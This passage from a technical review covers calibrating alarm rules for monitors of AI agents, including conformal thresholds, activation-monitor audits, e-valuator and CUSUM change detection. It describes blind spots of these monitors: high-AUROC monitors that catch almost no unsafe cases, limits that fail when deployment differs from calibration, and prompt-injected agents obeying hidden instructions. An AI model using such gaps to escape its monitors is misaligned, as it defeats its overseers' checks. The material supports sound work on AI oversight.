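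The extra confidence reduces power. A cut-off that allows one false alarm among 99 has an average false-alarm rate of 2/100, so the rule's false-alarm rate is typically less than half of the permitted 5%. In the simulation by Tong and colleagues, the scores of the two groups followed bell curves two standard deviations apart. On such scores, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% reduces power from 64% to 48%. Schirmer and colleagues likewise found that conformal risk control caught more wrong answers to mathematics problems than the confidence bound did.

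How strict the threshold must be depends partly on which bound the operator uses. Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound when the error is yes-or-no, such as a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues used the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which also covers errors of varying size but is looser. With 99 trajectories, that bound would allow no false alarms.

Both methods can limit missed detections instead. The operator then calibrates on unacceptable trajectories and chooses the lowest cut-off that misses few enough of them. A single cut-off usually cannot keep both missed detections and false alarms low. When Schirmer and colleagues held missed detections to a low rate, the false-alarm rate was high.

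### Why 59 cases are the minimum

The most cautious cut-off that a calibration set can supply is its single lowest score, which produces no false alarms within the set. Even this cut-off is too lenient if none of the n trajectories happens to fall below c. Each one stays above c with probability 0.95, so all of them do with probability 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence this must be at most 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

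With 58 cases the probability is 5.1%, and with 59 it is 4.8%. An operator with fewer than 59 acceptable cases therefore cannot certify any cut-off this way, however good the scores are, and the method defaults to never raising an alarm. The minimum is 29 cases for a 10% budget and 299 for a 1% budget.

Conformal risk control needs only 19 cases for a 5% budget, because it controls just the average. The two methods allow these numbers of false alarms at that budget:

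| Acceptable calibration cases | Conformal risk control | Exact bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | No cut-off |
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 99 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 |

Only acceptable cases count towards the minimum, so the number of cases an operator must label depends on how often the system's output is acceptable. In the mathematics experiments of Schirmer and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and a small Mistral model solved 26%. To obtain 59 correct solutions, an operator would need to label about 66 from Claude but about 227 from the Mistral model. The cases must also be independent, since ten attempts at one task provide less information than single attempts at ten different tasks.

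### Cut-offs that change over a run

Some verifiers give lower scores at certain stages of a run even when nothing is wrong. A single cut-off then produces most of its false alarms at those stages and may be too lenient elsewhere. Researchers who monitor robots often let the cut-off vary with time.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses 30% of the successful calibration runs to find the average failure score at each step. It then records the largest scaled deviation from that average in each remaining run, and uses these values to set the cut-off for every step. Each run again contributes one number, so the false-alarm limit applies to the whole run. *ReAP* (2026) also tested cut-offs calibrated separately at each point in a run, but a 5% false-alarm limit at each point doesn't guarantee a 5% limit for the whole run.

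### What counts as one case

The 5% is a share of whichever alarm unit is chosen. A cut-off calibrated on the scores of individual steps limits false alarms to 5% of steps, not 5% of runs.

An alarm can also affect the monitor's later checks. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that predict when machines will need maintenance. The monitor checks a machine's record one window at a time and adds a window to the history used in later checks only if it passes, so one mistaken rejection can lead to a series of them. The aim was to reject at most 5% of the windows in which nothing was wrong. Calibration on single windows gave an average false rejection rate of 9.8% for machines that ran until they failed. Calibration on whole trajectories, which included the effects of earlier rejections, kept the rate below 5% for every monitor on both of the study's datasets.

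The unit used for calibration should match how people will use the system. If an agent may retry a task several times and each alarm takes up a reviewer's time, the natural unit is the task with all its attempts. A cut-off calibrated on single attempts gives little information about how often such a task will raise an alarm.

### An audit of activation monitors

Gao examined what happens when high-quality scores are used to trigger alarms. The scores came from activation monitors, which are small classifiers trained on the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. These monitors take little compute to run, and researchers usually judge them by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case (one with the event the monitor is meant to predict) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative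 case, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every positive case ranks above every negative one.

Gao set cut-offs for budgets of 5% and 10% on four benchmarks, using the exact bound at 95% confidence. High scores are suspicious here, so each unit is represented by its highest score. The table shows the results for a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text.

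| Benchmark | Event to predict | Alarm unit | Negative calibration units | AUROC | 5% budget: false alarms / power | 10% budget: false alarms / power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | The input is high-stakes | One input | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| LASR | The model will refuse | One request | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | The agent will obey an attacker | Ten attempts at one case | 100 | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
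| ST-WebAgentBench | The agent's task will fail | One task template | 23 | 0.871 | No cut-off | No cut-off |

The activations helped on the first two benchmarks. At the 5% budget, adding them to the text features raised power by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure and by 11 on LASR. But Gao had required a power of at least 80% at both budgets, and no monitor achieved this on any benchmark.

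AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads through a tool. Gao's monitor scored the agent just after it had read the hidden instruction, to predict whether the agent would carry it out. The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the score crossed the cut-off on any safe attempt, and as a detection if it did so on any unsafe attempt. A case with both safe and unsafe attempts entered both counts. Gao describes this as a stress test for systems that may retry a task. The results do not estimate how the monitor would perform on a single run, or in a system that stops at the first alarm.

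The monitor that used only visible text caught 5% of the unsafe cases with ten attempts per case, and 36% with one attempt per case and a newly calibrated 5% cut-off. Gao also repeated the single-attempt analysis for each of the ten attempts, but only four left enough negative cases to set a 5% cut-off.

### Too few calibration cases

ST-WebAgentBench, which tests agents that operate business software through a browser, supplied only 23 independent negative units for calibration. A 10% false-alarm budget requires 29 and a 5% budget requires 59, so the procedure set no cut-off and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao recorded this as an abstention because a false-alarm rate of zero would look like a success when it only meant that the monitor was switched off.

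Under conformal risk control, the 23 units would have been enough to set a cut-off. It would be their highest score, and the average false-alarm rate would be 1/24, or 4.2%. But with so few units, 31% of calibration sets would give a true rate above 5%. The operator can collect more cases, accept a larger budget or settle for the weaker guarantee, which covers only the average rate. The monitor may be good, as its AUROC of 0.87 suggests, but the data are not enough to show that its false-alarm rate is within the budget.

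### A deployment unlike the calibration set

AgentDojo had enough calibration cases, with 100. At the 10% false-alarm budget, the procedure allowed four of them to cross the cut-off, which gave an upper bound of 8.9% on the false-alarm rate. On the test cases, however, the activations-only monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 (18.7%) and the combined monitor on 15 of 75 (20.0%).

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, there would have been about four false alarms on average. Gao calculates that the chance of 14 or more would then be only 0.17%, even allowing for an unlucky calibration set. The two groups of cases came from the same benchmark but involved different user tasks, which was apparently enough to invalidate the limit.

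The false-alarm limit may also hold overall but fail for one kind of task. With the limit set at 5%, the text-based monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of AgentDojo's negative cases. There were two false alarms, both in tasks involving the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. These numbers are small, but the calibration did not cover each kind of task separately.

A larger calibration set would not have solved this problem, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution. Operators also can't tell from the cut-off that conditions have changed. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) therefore advises them to recalibrate in each new environment instead of reusing a cut-off from another. That isn't always possible. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, the calibration runs came from tasks the robot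 had already seen, so the guarantee held only approximately for new ones.

### Scores that rank well but do not separate

More calibration data does not help if safe and unsafe cases receive similar scores in the range where the cut-off has to lie. AUROC can be high despite this overlap, because it averages over all pairs of safe and unsafe cases, and most pairs are far from the cut-off. For example, if 8% of safe cases score higher than every unsafe case and the other 92% score lower than every unsafe case, the AUROC is 0.92. To keep false alarms to 5%, the cut-off must lie above some of that top 8%, and therefore above every unsafe case, so the power is zero. With a limit of 8%, the cut-off could lie below every unsafe case and catch them all.

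Similarly, on AgentDojo, one of Gao's secondary monitors, which averaged the activations over the agent's whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 unsafe cases at the 5% budget and four at 10%. These figures are not quite comparable, because the AUROC was measured on single attempts and the detections on cases of ten attempts. Measured on cases, the main monitors had an AUROC of about 0.80. At the 5% budget, the monitor based on activations alone caught two of the 38 cases and the combined one caught one.

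Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases before the test, which produced 38. Gao therefore labels the AgentDojo result "support-insufficient" and did not add or rerun cases to reach 40. The shortage of two cases barely affects the main finding. If the secondary monitor caught 10% of unsafe cases, it would have only about a 2% chance of missing all 38. A more serious limitation is that the test covered one small model, one type of attack and four groups of tasks. It shows that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still detect almost nothing, but not how common this is. Gao does not claim that activation monitors fail in general.

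Choosing the monitor with the highest AUROC can make the alarms worse. In an exploratory test on LASR, Gao trained a monitor to perform well at false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% false-alarm budget its power rose from 78% to 81% and its false-alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Gao had already seen the test results before training this monitor, and a version aimed at the 5% budget reduced power from 72% to 57%. The test therefore shows that selecting by AUROC can fail, but not that this training method reliably improves monitors.

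When the scores of right and wrong answers overlap at the cut-off, a better verifier can help more than any change in calibration. Schirmer and colleagues scored the Mistral model's mathematics in two ways. One used a process reward model, and the other used the lowest probability that Mistral had assigned to any token in the step, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. At a false-alarm budget of 30%, the rules caught over 90% of the wrong answers with the reward model's scores and about half with Mistral's own probabilities.

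## When does a learned classifier beat a fixed threshold?

With a fixed threshold, only the lowest rating in a run determines whether an alarm is raised, so most of the verifier's output goes unused. Nine mediocre ratings in a row may be a sign of trouble, but they raise no alarm if each one is above the threshold. A learned rule is meant to use the whole sequence, through a second model trained on past cases.

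### Learned scores and learned rules

Almost every monitor contains a learned component. Schirmer and colleagues applied fixed thresholds to scores from process reward models and Llama Guard, both of which are trained classifiers. The operator must still choose whether to apply a threshold to each score directly or first train another model that combines the scores so far into an evidence statistic.

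Whether or not the score is learned, the decision rule usually ends in a cut-off. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes monitors fitted only on healthy runs, so the operator doesn't have to label failures. The monitors measure how surprising the agent's behaviour is, but the alarm comes from CUSUM, a classical method that keeps a running total and triggers when it crosses a cut-off.

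Chen and colleagues use an algorithm to learn what counts as a warning pattern. It uses AND and OR to combine simple yes-or-no checks, such as whether a tool call failed or whether the agent repeated an action. It searches for a combination that appears repeatedly in runs that need help but rarely in runs that don't. The combination then stays fixed, and the rule intervenes when the accumulated product reaches 1/α, where α is a preset error parameter.

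In a test on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, with a small Ministral model as the agent, the rule saved 34.46% of the tokens and wrongly stopped 13.64% of the runs that needed no intervention. Among the runs it let finish, the share with a correct solution rose from 18.33% to 21.59%. These percentages imply that the rule stopped only about 30% of the failing runs. They are also consistent with a test of 120 runs in which 22 succeeded and the rule stopped three of those 22. If the test was that small, the true false-alarm rate could be well above or below 13.64%.

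### From ratings to a likelihood ratio

E-valuator, a method Sadhuka and colleagues posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, learns the evidence statistic, which is the likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of ratings. The probability of a particular sequence of eight ratings in a failing run is unknown, and estimating it directly would take an enormous number of cases. It is much easier to train a classifier to estimate, from the ratings so far, the probability that the run will end in a right answer.

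Bayes' rule turns that estimate into a likelihood ratio. If g is the classifier's estimate and π is the share of past runs that ended in a right answer,

likelihood ratio = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π)

Suppose the agent succeeds in 57% of runs, and after step 3 the classifier gives the current run a 30% chance of success. The first factor is 0.70/0.30 = 2.33 and the second is 0.57/0.43 = 1.33, so the ratio is 3.1. This means the ratings are about three times as probable in a failing run as in a successful one. If the classifier had given 57%, the ratio would be 1, because the ratings would not have changed the operator's initial estimate.

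The second factor removes the base rate, which matters because the false-alarm rate is calculated only over successful runs. Sadhuka and colleagues show the problem with a hypothetical verifier that accurately gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1% a 50% chance. If an operator who wanted at most 1% false alarms stopped every run rated below 0.01, the false-alarm rate would be about 50%, because the low-rated group is so large that it contains about half of all successful runs.

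E-valuator has a separate classifier for each step. The one for step 5 takes five ratings as input and trains on past runs that lasted at least five steps. Each classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies every rating by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Since π comes from all runs, including short ones, the ratio also includes evidence from a run's length. If failing runs tend to last longer, reaching step 12 raises the ratio even when the ratings are ordinary.

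### Why the ratio needs a calibrated cut-off

With exact likelihood ratios, the operator could use Ville's inequality to set the cut-off at 1/α without calibration. Estimated ratios don't have this guarantee, because estimation errors can push the expected ratio above 1 in successful runs. Suppose low ratings occur at 10% of steps in successful runs and 40% in failing ones, but the training cases happen to give an estimate of 7% for successful runs. A low rating then multiplies the ratio by 5.7 instead of 4. In a successful run, the expected ratio grows by 15% per step, and after ten independent steps it is about 4 when it should still be 1.

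Fitting a separate classifier at each step adds to the error. The estimate at step 6 need not be consistent with the one at step 5, so the estimated ratio can jump even if the new rating was uninformative, and a single jump past the cut-off raises an alarm.

The error shows up in practice. Sadhuka and colleagues tested a version with the 1/α cut-off and a randomized decision at the last step, and its false-alarm rate exceeded the budget on four of six datasets. Schirmer and colleagues tested the plain 1/α version on mathematics solutions by a small Mistral model, and its false-alarm rate exceeded budgets of 5% and 10%.

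E-valuator therefore sets its cut-off from past cases, as a fixed threshold rule does. It splits the calibration set at random and fits the classifiers on one half. To set the cut-off, it takes the highest ratio from each successful run in the other half and applies the exact binomial bound. The halves must be separate because a classifier usually does better on the cases it was trained on. If the same runs were used for both steps, the successful ones would tend to have lower ratios than new successful runs, so the cut-off would be too low and cause too many false alarms. With the split, the false-alarm limit holds however bad the estimated ratios are, though a poor classifier reduces power.

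Splitting the labelled cases between training and calibration means that more are needed. Sadhuka and colleagues reserve a tenth of the error budget for the chance of an unlucky calibration set, so a 5% budget becomes a 4.5% limit that must hold with 99.5% confidence. Meeting that limit takes at least 116 successful runs in the calibration half alone. If the agent is right 57% of the time, the operator must label about 407 runs in total. A fixed threshold with the same limits would need about half as many, since it has no classifier to train.

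Chen and colleagues use the same runs for learning and calibration instead of splitting them. This requires them to assume that the learned rule is stable, meaning that its behaviour would change little if one training run were replaced.

### The case for the learned rule

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six datasets, three of mathematics problems and three of other questions. Two of the three agents, Aviary and OctoTools, called tools, and their verifier, the language model Claude Haiku 3.5, gave a probability of success after each call. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step, and a process reward model rated its steps. In the main experiments, the researchers used 20% of the runs for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this over 50 random splits.

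HotpotQA asks questions whose answers combine facts from several articles. With a false-alarm budget of 40%, the results were:

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the raw rating falls below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated likelihood ratio, cut-off of 1/α with a randomized last step | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Fixed threshold on the raw rating, calibrated | 12% | 36% |

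Only the last two rules stayed within the budget, and e-valuator caught more than twice as many failing runs as the fixed threshold. Among rules that kept to their budgets, it had the highest or joint-highest power on all six datasets. But a budget of 40% is very lenient, and a monitor that ended nearly a third of successful runs would be of little use to most people.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, E-valuator stopped runs early and kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of its tokens. The other rules needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. E-valuator clearly beat those rules, but the absolute gain was small, since skipping a random 16% of the problems would also use about 84% of the tokens and keep about 84% of the accuracy. The best result, 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens on one dataset, is a more convincing improvement over random skipping.

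### The case for the fixed threshold

Schirmer and colleagues, in July 2026, saw less value in the added complexity. They compared two fixed thresholds, one set by conformal risk control and the other by a confidence bound, with two versions of e-valuator, one using the 1/α cut-off and the other the calibrated cut-off. They used the mathematics solutions, the red-teaming conversations that Llama Guard scored, and FineHarm, a set of single responses. A small model trained to spot harmful text scored the FineHarm responses token by token.

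| Test | Power | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Calibrated e-valuator about level with the confidence-bound threshold | Thresholds earlier, about halfway through the solution |
| FineHarm | Thresholds highest, close to 100% | Thresholds earlier |
| Red-teaming conversations | Calibrated e-valuator highest, but below 80% | Thresholds earlier |

The choice of score affected power more than the choice of rule did. When Mistral's own token probabilities replaced the reward model's ratings, power fell from above 90% to around 50% for all four rules.

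### Coarse scores

The two papers disagree partly because of the ratings they used. On HotpotQA, the calibrated threshold had a false-alarm rate of only 12% when 40% was allowed. This is odd because its cut-off came from the same procedure as e-valuator's, and that procedure depends only on how the calibration runs rank. If no runs tied, the two rules should have had similar false-alarm rates.

Ties probably explain this. Claude Haiku wrote its probabilities as text, and language models tend to write round numbers. Suppose 12% of successful runs have a lowest rating below 0.3, and another 30% have a lowest rating of exactly 0.3. A threshold can then stop 12% or 42% of the successful runs, but nothing in between. A likelihood ratio breaks most of these ties, because two runs with the same lowest rating seldom have the same ratings throughout.

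E-valuator's 78% power and the calibrated threshold's 36% are not directly comparable because the two rules had different false-alarm rates. The first rule in the HotpotQA table is also a fixed threshold, set at 0.4. Applying the calibrated threshold to a random 60% of runs and the 0.4 threshold to the other 40% would match e-valuator's 31% false-alarm rate and give 55% power. E-valuator's lead would shrink from 42 percentage points to 23, which is still large, so ties cannot explain all of its advantage. On MATH, where the reward model produced fine-grained probabilities, e-valuator again had more power than the calibrated threshold.

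The running example is an extreme case of coarse scores, because the judge either flags a session or doesn't. A fixed threshold on a single flag can only raise an alarm at the first flag or never. An acceptable assistant has 4.76% of its sessions flagged, so alarming at the first flag would give it a more than 99% chance of a false alarm within 100 sessions. Counting the flags solves this problem, and since the example supplies the flag rates, the operator can compute the likelihood ratio without training a classifier.

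So adding up evidence and learning how to weigh it are separate improvements. Neither team tested a running average of the ratings with a calibrated cut-off, which would add up evidence without learning. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of e-valuator's advantage comes from the trained classifiers and how much from using more than one rating.

### Weak and strong verifiers

Combining scores helps most when each score is weak. As an illustration, suppose a run has ten independent scores that follow a bell curve, and the false-alarm rate is 30%. One rule uses the lowest score and the other uses the average of all ten. Their power depends on how a failing run differs from a successful one:

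| Scores in a failing run | Lowest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| All slightly low (AUROC of 0.65 for each score) | 66% | 88% |
| All clearly low (AUROC of 0.90 for each score) | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| One low by three standard deviations, the rest normal | 91% | 66% |

The average works best when the problem affects the whole run but each score shows it only faintly. If each score shows it clearly, one score is enough. The lowest score works best when the problem shows at one step, because averaging dilutes the bad score with nine normal ones. E-valuator's logistic regressions add up weighted ratings, so they behave more like the average than the lowest score. Real ratings from the same run repeat much of the same information, so combining them helps less than in the first row.

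The experiments roughly fit this pattern. The learned rule did well with the verifiers that Sadhuka and colleagues used, which had average AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. The reward model in the other study was strong enough for every rule to do well on Mistral's answers, and the FineHarm verifier was stronger still. The learned rule had the highest power only in the red-teaming conversations, where the verifier was weaker. But the two studies also used different agents and tasks, so verifier quality is a plausible but unproven explanation.

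### Too few failures to learn from

The size of the calibration set probably matters less, at least on MATH. Sadhuka and colleagues varied it and found little effect on false alarms or power, except that results were noisier with only 100 labelled runs. That leaves about 28 successful runs for setting the cut-off. E-valuator needs 49 for a 10% false-alarm budget, so it would raise no alarms.

The number of failures can limit a learned classifier more than the number of labelled runs does. Of every 100 labelled runs, 50 would go to training the classifiers. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did on MATH, only about five of those 50 would be failures. The classifiers for later steps would have fewer still, because some runs end early. After the last step with both successes and failures to train on, e-valuator reuses its last classifier. A fixed threshold needs no failures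 to limit false alarms.

### Which rule is faster?

The two papers also reach opposite conclusions about speed. Schirmer and colleagues average delay only over the failures a rule catches, so rules with different power are averaged over different runs. Suppose there are 100 failing runs. Rule A catches 60 of them, each 40% of the way through. Rule B catches the same 60 at the same moments, plus 20 harder ones 90% of the way through. Rule B's average delay is 52.5% and rule A's is 40%, although B is no later than A on any run. If missed runs count as a delay of 100%, the averages become 62% for B and 64% for A.

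Extra late catches can explain only part of the difference in delay. On MATH, the calibrated e-valuator and the confidence-bound threshold had similar power. If one rule catches 90% of the failing runs halfway through, and the other catches the same runs at the same moments plus another 3% at the very end, the average delay rises only from 50% to 51.6%. A much larger gap means that the learned rule was slower on the same runs, or that the two rules caught very different runs. On FineHarm, the thresholds had higher power, so extra catches can't explain the learned rule's longer delay. The simplest explanation is that a threshold can act on the first low score, while a rule that adds up evidence may need several.

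Sadhuka and colleagues instead report the average number of steps before a failing run is rejected. On MATH at a 30% budget, it was 5.5 for e-valuator and at least 6.8 for the other rules. On HotpotQA at 40%, it was 3.2 for e-valuator and 4.3 for the calibrated threshold. If missed runs count at their full length, as the term "average run length" suggests, this measure favours the rule with more power. It suits an operator who wants to save tokens, because every missed run uses its full allowance. Accumulating evidence doesn't always take long, since many of e-valuator's alarms on MATH came right after the agent's first action.

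Neither team measured the delay between the mistake and the alarm. An alarm at step 1 may mean that the first step was bad or that the problem looked hard, and stopping at once saves the most tokens in both cases. An operator who wants to catch a harmful action as it happens would learn more from the time between the action and the alarm.

### Lessons from early classification of time series

Researchers have compared similar rules for the early classification of time series. A classifier predicts the type of a sequence, such as sensor readings from a healthy or a failing machine, while the data are still coming in. A second component, the trigger, determines when to accept the prediction. Wrong predictions and delays both carry penalties, and the aim is to keep the average total low. These studies don't limit the false-alarm rate, so the results don't carry over directly to monitors that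 must keep false alarms below a set rate, but they do show how well different triggers perform with the same classifier.

Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, sorted the triggers by the information they use. The simplest accept a guess once the classifier's latest confidence passes a threshold. Others use the sequence of past guesses or confidences, and some estimate whether waiting would be worthwhile. The researchers then tested a range of triggers with the same classifier.

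In the first test, on 77 datasets, all errors carried the same penalty and the penalty for delay rose steadily. The simple confidence threshold finished in the top group of four, ahead of both triggers that used the sequence of past guesses. In the second test, on 34 datasets, the penalty for missing an anomaly was 100 times that for a false alarm, and the penalty for delay grew exponentially. The threshold dropped out of the top group. It still did fairly well because it had usually acted before the delay penalty began to rise sharply, after about 60% of the series.

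Economy, the overall winner of the second test, compares the expected loss from deciding now with the expected loss from deciding at each later time. Stopping Rule, a close competitor, is much simpler. It learns only three weights, which it applies to the classifier's confidence in its best guess, that guess's lead over the second-best, and the fraction of the series seen so far. It acts when the weighted sum exceeds zero.

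In *Alert*, Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to make the stopping decision itself. The network estimates the values of waiting and stopping at each of 20 points in the series, and it stops when stopping has the higher value. This rule is still a cut-off, set at zero on the difference between the two values. The training data are easy to produce because the past series are complete, so the researchers can calculate the loss from stopping at any point.

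On 30 datasets, the researchers gave learned and hand-made triggers the same inputs. When the only input was a coarse level of confidence, the learned trigger did worse, and at one cost setting the hand-made trigger Economy beat it on almost 85% of the datasets. Learned triggers caught up as the inputs became richer, and one that combined several standard features had the best average rank when error costs were unequal. It tended to decide later than its competitors, but the reduction in error costs usually exceeded the added cost of delay. With equal error costs and a steady cost of delay, the triggers did not differ significantly. The researchers caution that the gains may partly come from differences in training objectives and models rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

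When monitoring AI agents, one kind of error is often more harmful than the other. For example, a missed deletion can be far worse than an unnecessary pause. This imbalance is a reason to consider a learned trigger, although a low average loss does not guarantee a limit on false alarms. An operator could add that guarantee with the calibration procedure that e-valuator uses, which works for any statistic, by applying it to the difference between the two learned values and setting the cut-off on a separate set of successful runs.

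### Choosing between them

A fixed threshold works well when the harm happens in one step and the verifier can detect it. If an agent may be about to delete a shared folder, a very low score for that action should be enough to trigger intervention, and 20 harmless actions beforehand should not offset that score. A fixed threshold is also safer when the operator has very few labelled failures, or has to replace the verifier often and would need to retrain a learned classifier each time.

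Learned rules are better suited than fixed thresholds to problems that build up, such as a coding agent that keeps trying variations of a fix that doesn't work. Each attempt may look reasonable by itself, so no single score is low enough to trigger an alarm. The case for learning is stronger if the verifier outputs coarse probabilities, if its ratings normally fall at certain stages of a run, or if the operator wants to combine several signals. The classifier also needs enough failures to train on, including failures in long runs.

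An operator can combine the strengths of a threshold and a learned rule by giving the classifier the lowest score so far as an extra input, alongside the average score and the current step. The classifier can then react to one terrible score as well as to many mediocre ones. With only a few inputs, like the three in Stopping Rule, a single classifier can serve every step, which takes fewer training cases than training a separate classifier for each step.

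The operator can check whether the learned rule is worth the trouble by running both rules on the same held-out cases. The rules should have the same actual false-alarm rate, not just the same false-alarm budget, and missed failures should count in the delay. With 100 failing runs, a 23-point difference in power would be hard to miss, but a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. If the difference is that small, the threshold's simplicity is a good reason to keep it.

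## How does a monitor detect that a system's behaviour has changed?

The rules so far apply to either a single run or a stream whose bad rate stays the same. But a deployed assistant may behave acceptably for months and then get worse, for example after a model update. Nobody knows in advance when the change will come, and the evidence from the good months makes the change harder to detect.

In the running example with true labels, Wald's test would usually accept the assistant within the first hundred or so sessions and stop, so it could not detect a change at session 1,000. An e-process keeps running, but the gambler loses money while the assistant is acceptable. The logarithm of her wealth falls by 0.0247 per session on average, so after 1,000 acceptable sessions her 1 unit has typically shrunk to about 0.00000000002. If the bad rate then rises to 5%, she needs about 670 sessions to win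 back her losses and reach the cut-off of 20, compared with about 73 if she had started betting when the rate changed.

### The CUSUM rule

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this problem by discarding old evidence that the system was acceptable. It adds up the same log likelihood ratios as Wald's test, but the total never falls below zero:

Wₙ = the larger of 0 and Wₙ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₙ)/f₀(xₙ)], starting from W₀ = 0

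The rule raises an alarm when W first reaches a cut-off h. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains why this works. Without the reset, the total tends to drift down before the change and up after it, so its lowest point marks roughly when the change happened. W measures how far the total has climbed since that point. W also equals the largest log likelihood ratio over all stretches of sessions that end now, so comparing it with h tests every possible starting point for the change at once.

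In the running example, a bad session adds 1.61 to W, and a good one subtracts 0.041 unless W is already zero. With a cut-off of ln 1000, or 6.91, the rule raises an alarm as soon as any stretch of consecutive sessions meets one of these conditions:

| Bad sessions | Length of the stretch |
|---|---|
| 5 | 32 sessions or fewer |
| 6 | 72 or fewer |
| 7 | 112 or fewer |
| 8 | 152 or fewer |

With each additional bad session, the stretch can be about 40 sessions longer. An acceptable assistant averages 1.5 bad sessions in 152, and an unacceptable one averages 7.6.

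The older alternative, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest observation with a cut-off, like the fixed thresholds on a verifier's ratings. Xie and colleagues note that it is the best rule for catching a change at the moment it occurs, but it has less power to detect small changes because it ignores past observations.

### Time between false alarms

Even an acceptable assistant will eventually have five bad sessions close together, so CUSUM is certain to raise a false alarm if the stream never ends. Its false-alarm rate over the whole stream is then 100%, so statisticians instead use the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a false alarm if no change ever occurs.

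CUSUM with cut-off h averages at least eʰ sessions between false alarms. To see why, suppose the gambler receives a new unit before every session and always stakes everything she has. Her bets are fair while the assistant is acceptable, so her expected wealth after n sessions is n, the number of units she has received. CUSUM raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio over some stretch of sessions up to that point reaches eʰ. The unit she received at the start of that stretch has then grown to at least eʰ, so her expected wealth at the alarm is at least eʰ. Because her bets are fair, this expected wealth also equals the expected number of units she has received by then, one per session. A cut-off of ln 1000 therefore gives an average of at least 1,000 sessions between false alarms.

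The delay in detecting a change is roughly the cut-off divided by the average step. With 5% bad sessions, the average step is 0.0413, so the delay is 6.91/0.0413, or about 167 sessions.

An exact calculation gives a delay of about 158 sessions and an average of about 70,000 sessions between false alarms, far more than the guaranteed 1,000. The guarantee is so low because it includes only one of the gambler's units. The units she received shortly before the suspicious stretch have grown almost as much, and the last bad session usually takes the total well past the cut-off.

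| Cut-off | Guaranteed sessions between false alarms | Actual average | Delay after a change to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 18 | 1,000 | 60 |
| 4.6 (ln 100) | 100 | 6,900 | 103 |
| 6.9 (ln 1000) | 1,000 | 70,000 | 158 |

An operator who can accept a false alarm every 1,000 sessions could therefore use a cut-off of 2.9 and detect the change about 100 sessions sooner. Raising the cut-off from 2.9 to 6.9 makes false alarms 70 times rarer but the delay only 2.6 times longer. This is typical of CUSUM, because the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the cut-off, while the delay grows only in proportion to it.

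These delays assume that W is at zero when the change happens, which is the worst case because any higher value is already closer to the alarm threshold. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging rules by their worst-case delay. George Moustakides later proved that no rule with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. His proof assumes independent observations and known distributions before and after the change, assumptions that *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls "extremely oversimplified" in practice.

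The trade-off can be less favourable with real data. *KAISEN* (2026) monitored models that predict patients' risk of disease, processing the patients in batches called windows. Doubling the alarm threshold raised the average time between false alarms from 10 windows to 52. It also reduced the number of deteriorating models detected from 41 to 38 out of 48, and raised the average delay among those detected from 1.46 windows to 2.87. On average, a degraded model had scored about 3,400 patients by the time of the alarm, instead of 1,800. These averages somewhat understate the added delay because they leave out missed models, and three more models were missed at the higher threshold.

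### When the rates are wrong

CUSUM's steps depend on the two bad rates the operator has specified. If the assistant's true rate is neither 1% nor 5%, the rule with a cut-off of 6.9 behaves as follows:

| True share of bad sessions | Average sessions until an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 70,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 |
| 3% | 480 |
| 5% | 158 |

An operator who would accept a rate of 2% gets a false alarm every 2,000 sessions instead of every 70,000. An operator who considers 3% unacceptable waits three times as long for an alarm at that rate as at 5%.

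Like Wald's test, the calculation assumes independent sessions, so a cluster of bad ones from a single user could trigger a false alarm. Xie therefore suggests that for language models, the relevant change is often in how each new score depends on earlier ones. A problem may also disappear before enough evidence has built up. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) studied classifiers that adapt to new data and found that adapting turns a lasting change in the data into a short burst of errors. CUSUM may miss the burst or raise the alarm after it has ended. In the running example, 50 sessions at the 5% rate add only about 2 to the total on average, far short of 6.9.

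### Ignoring harmless changes

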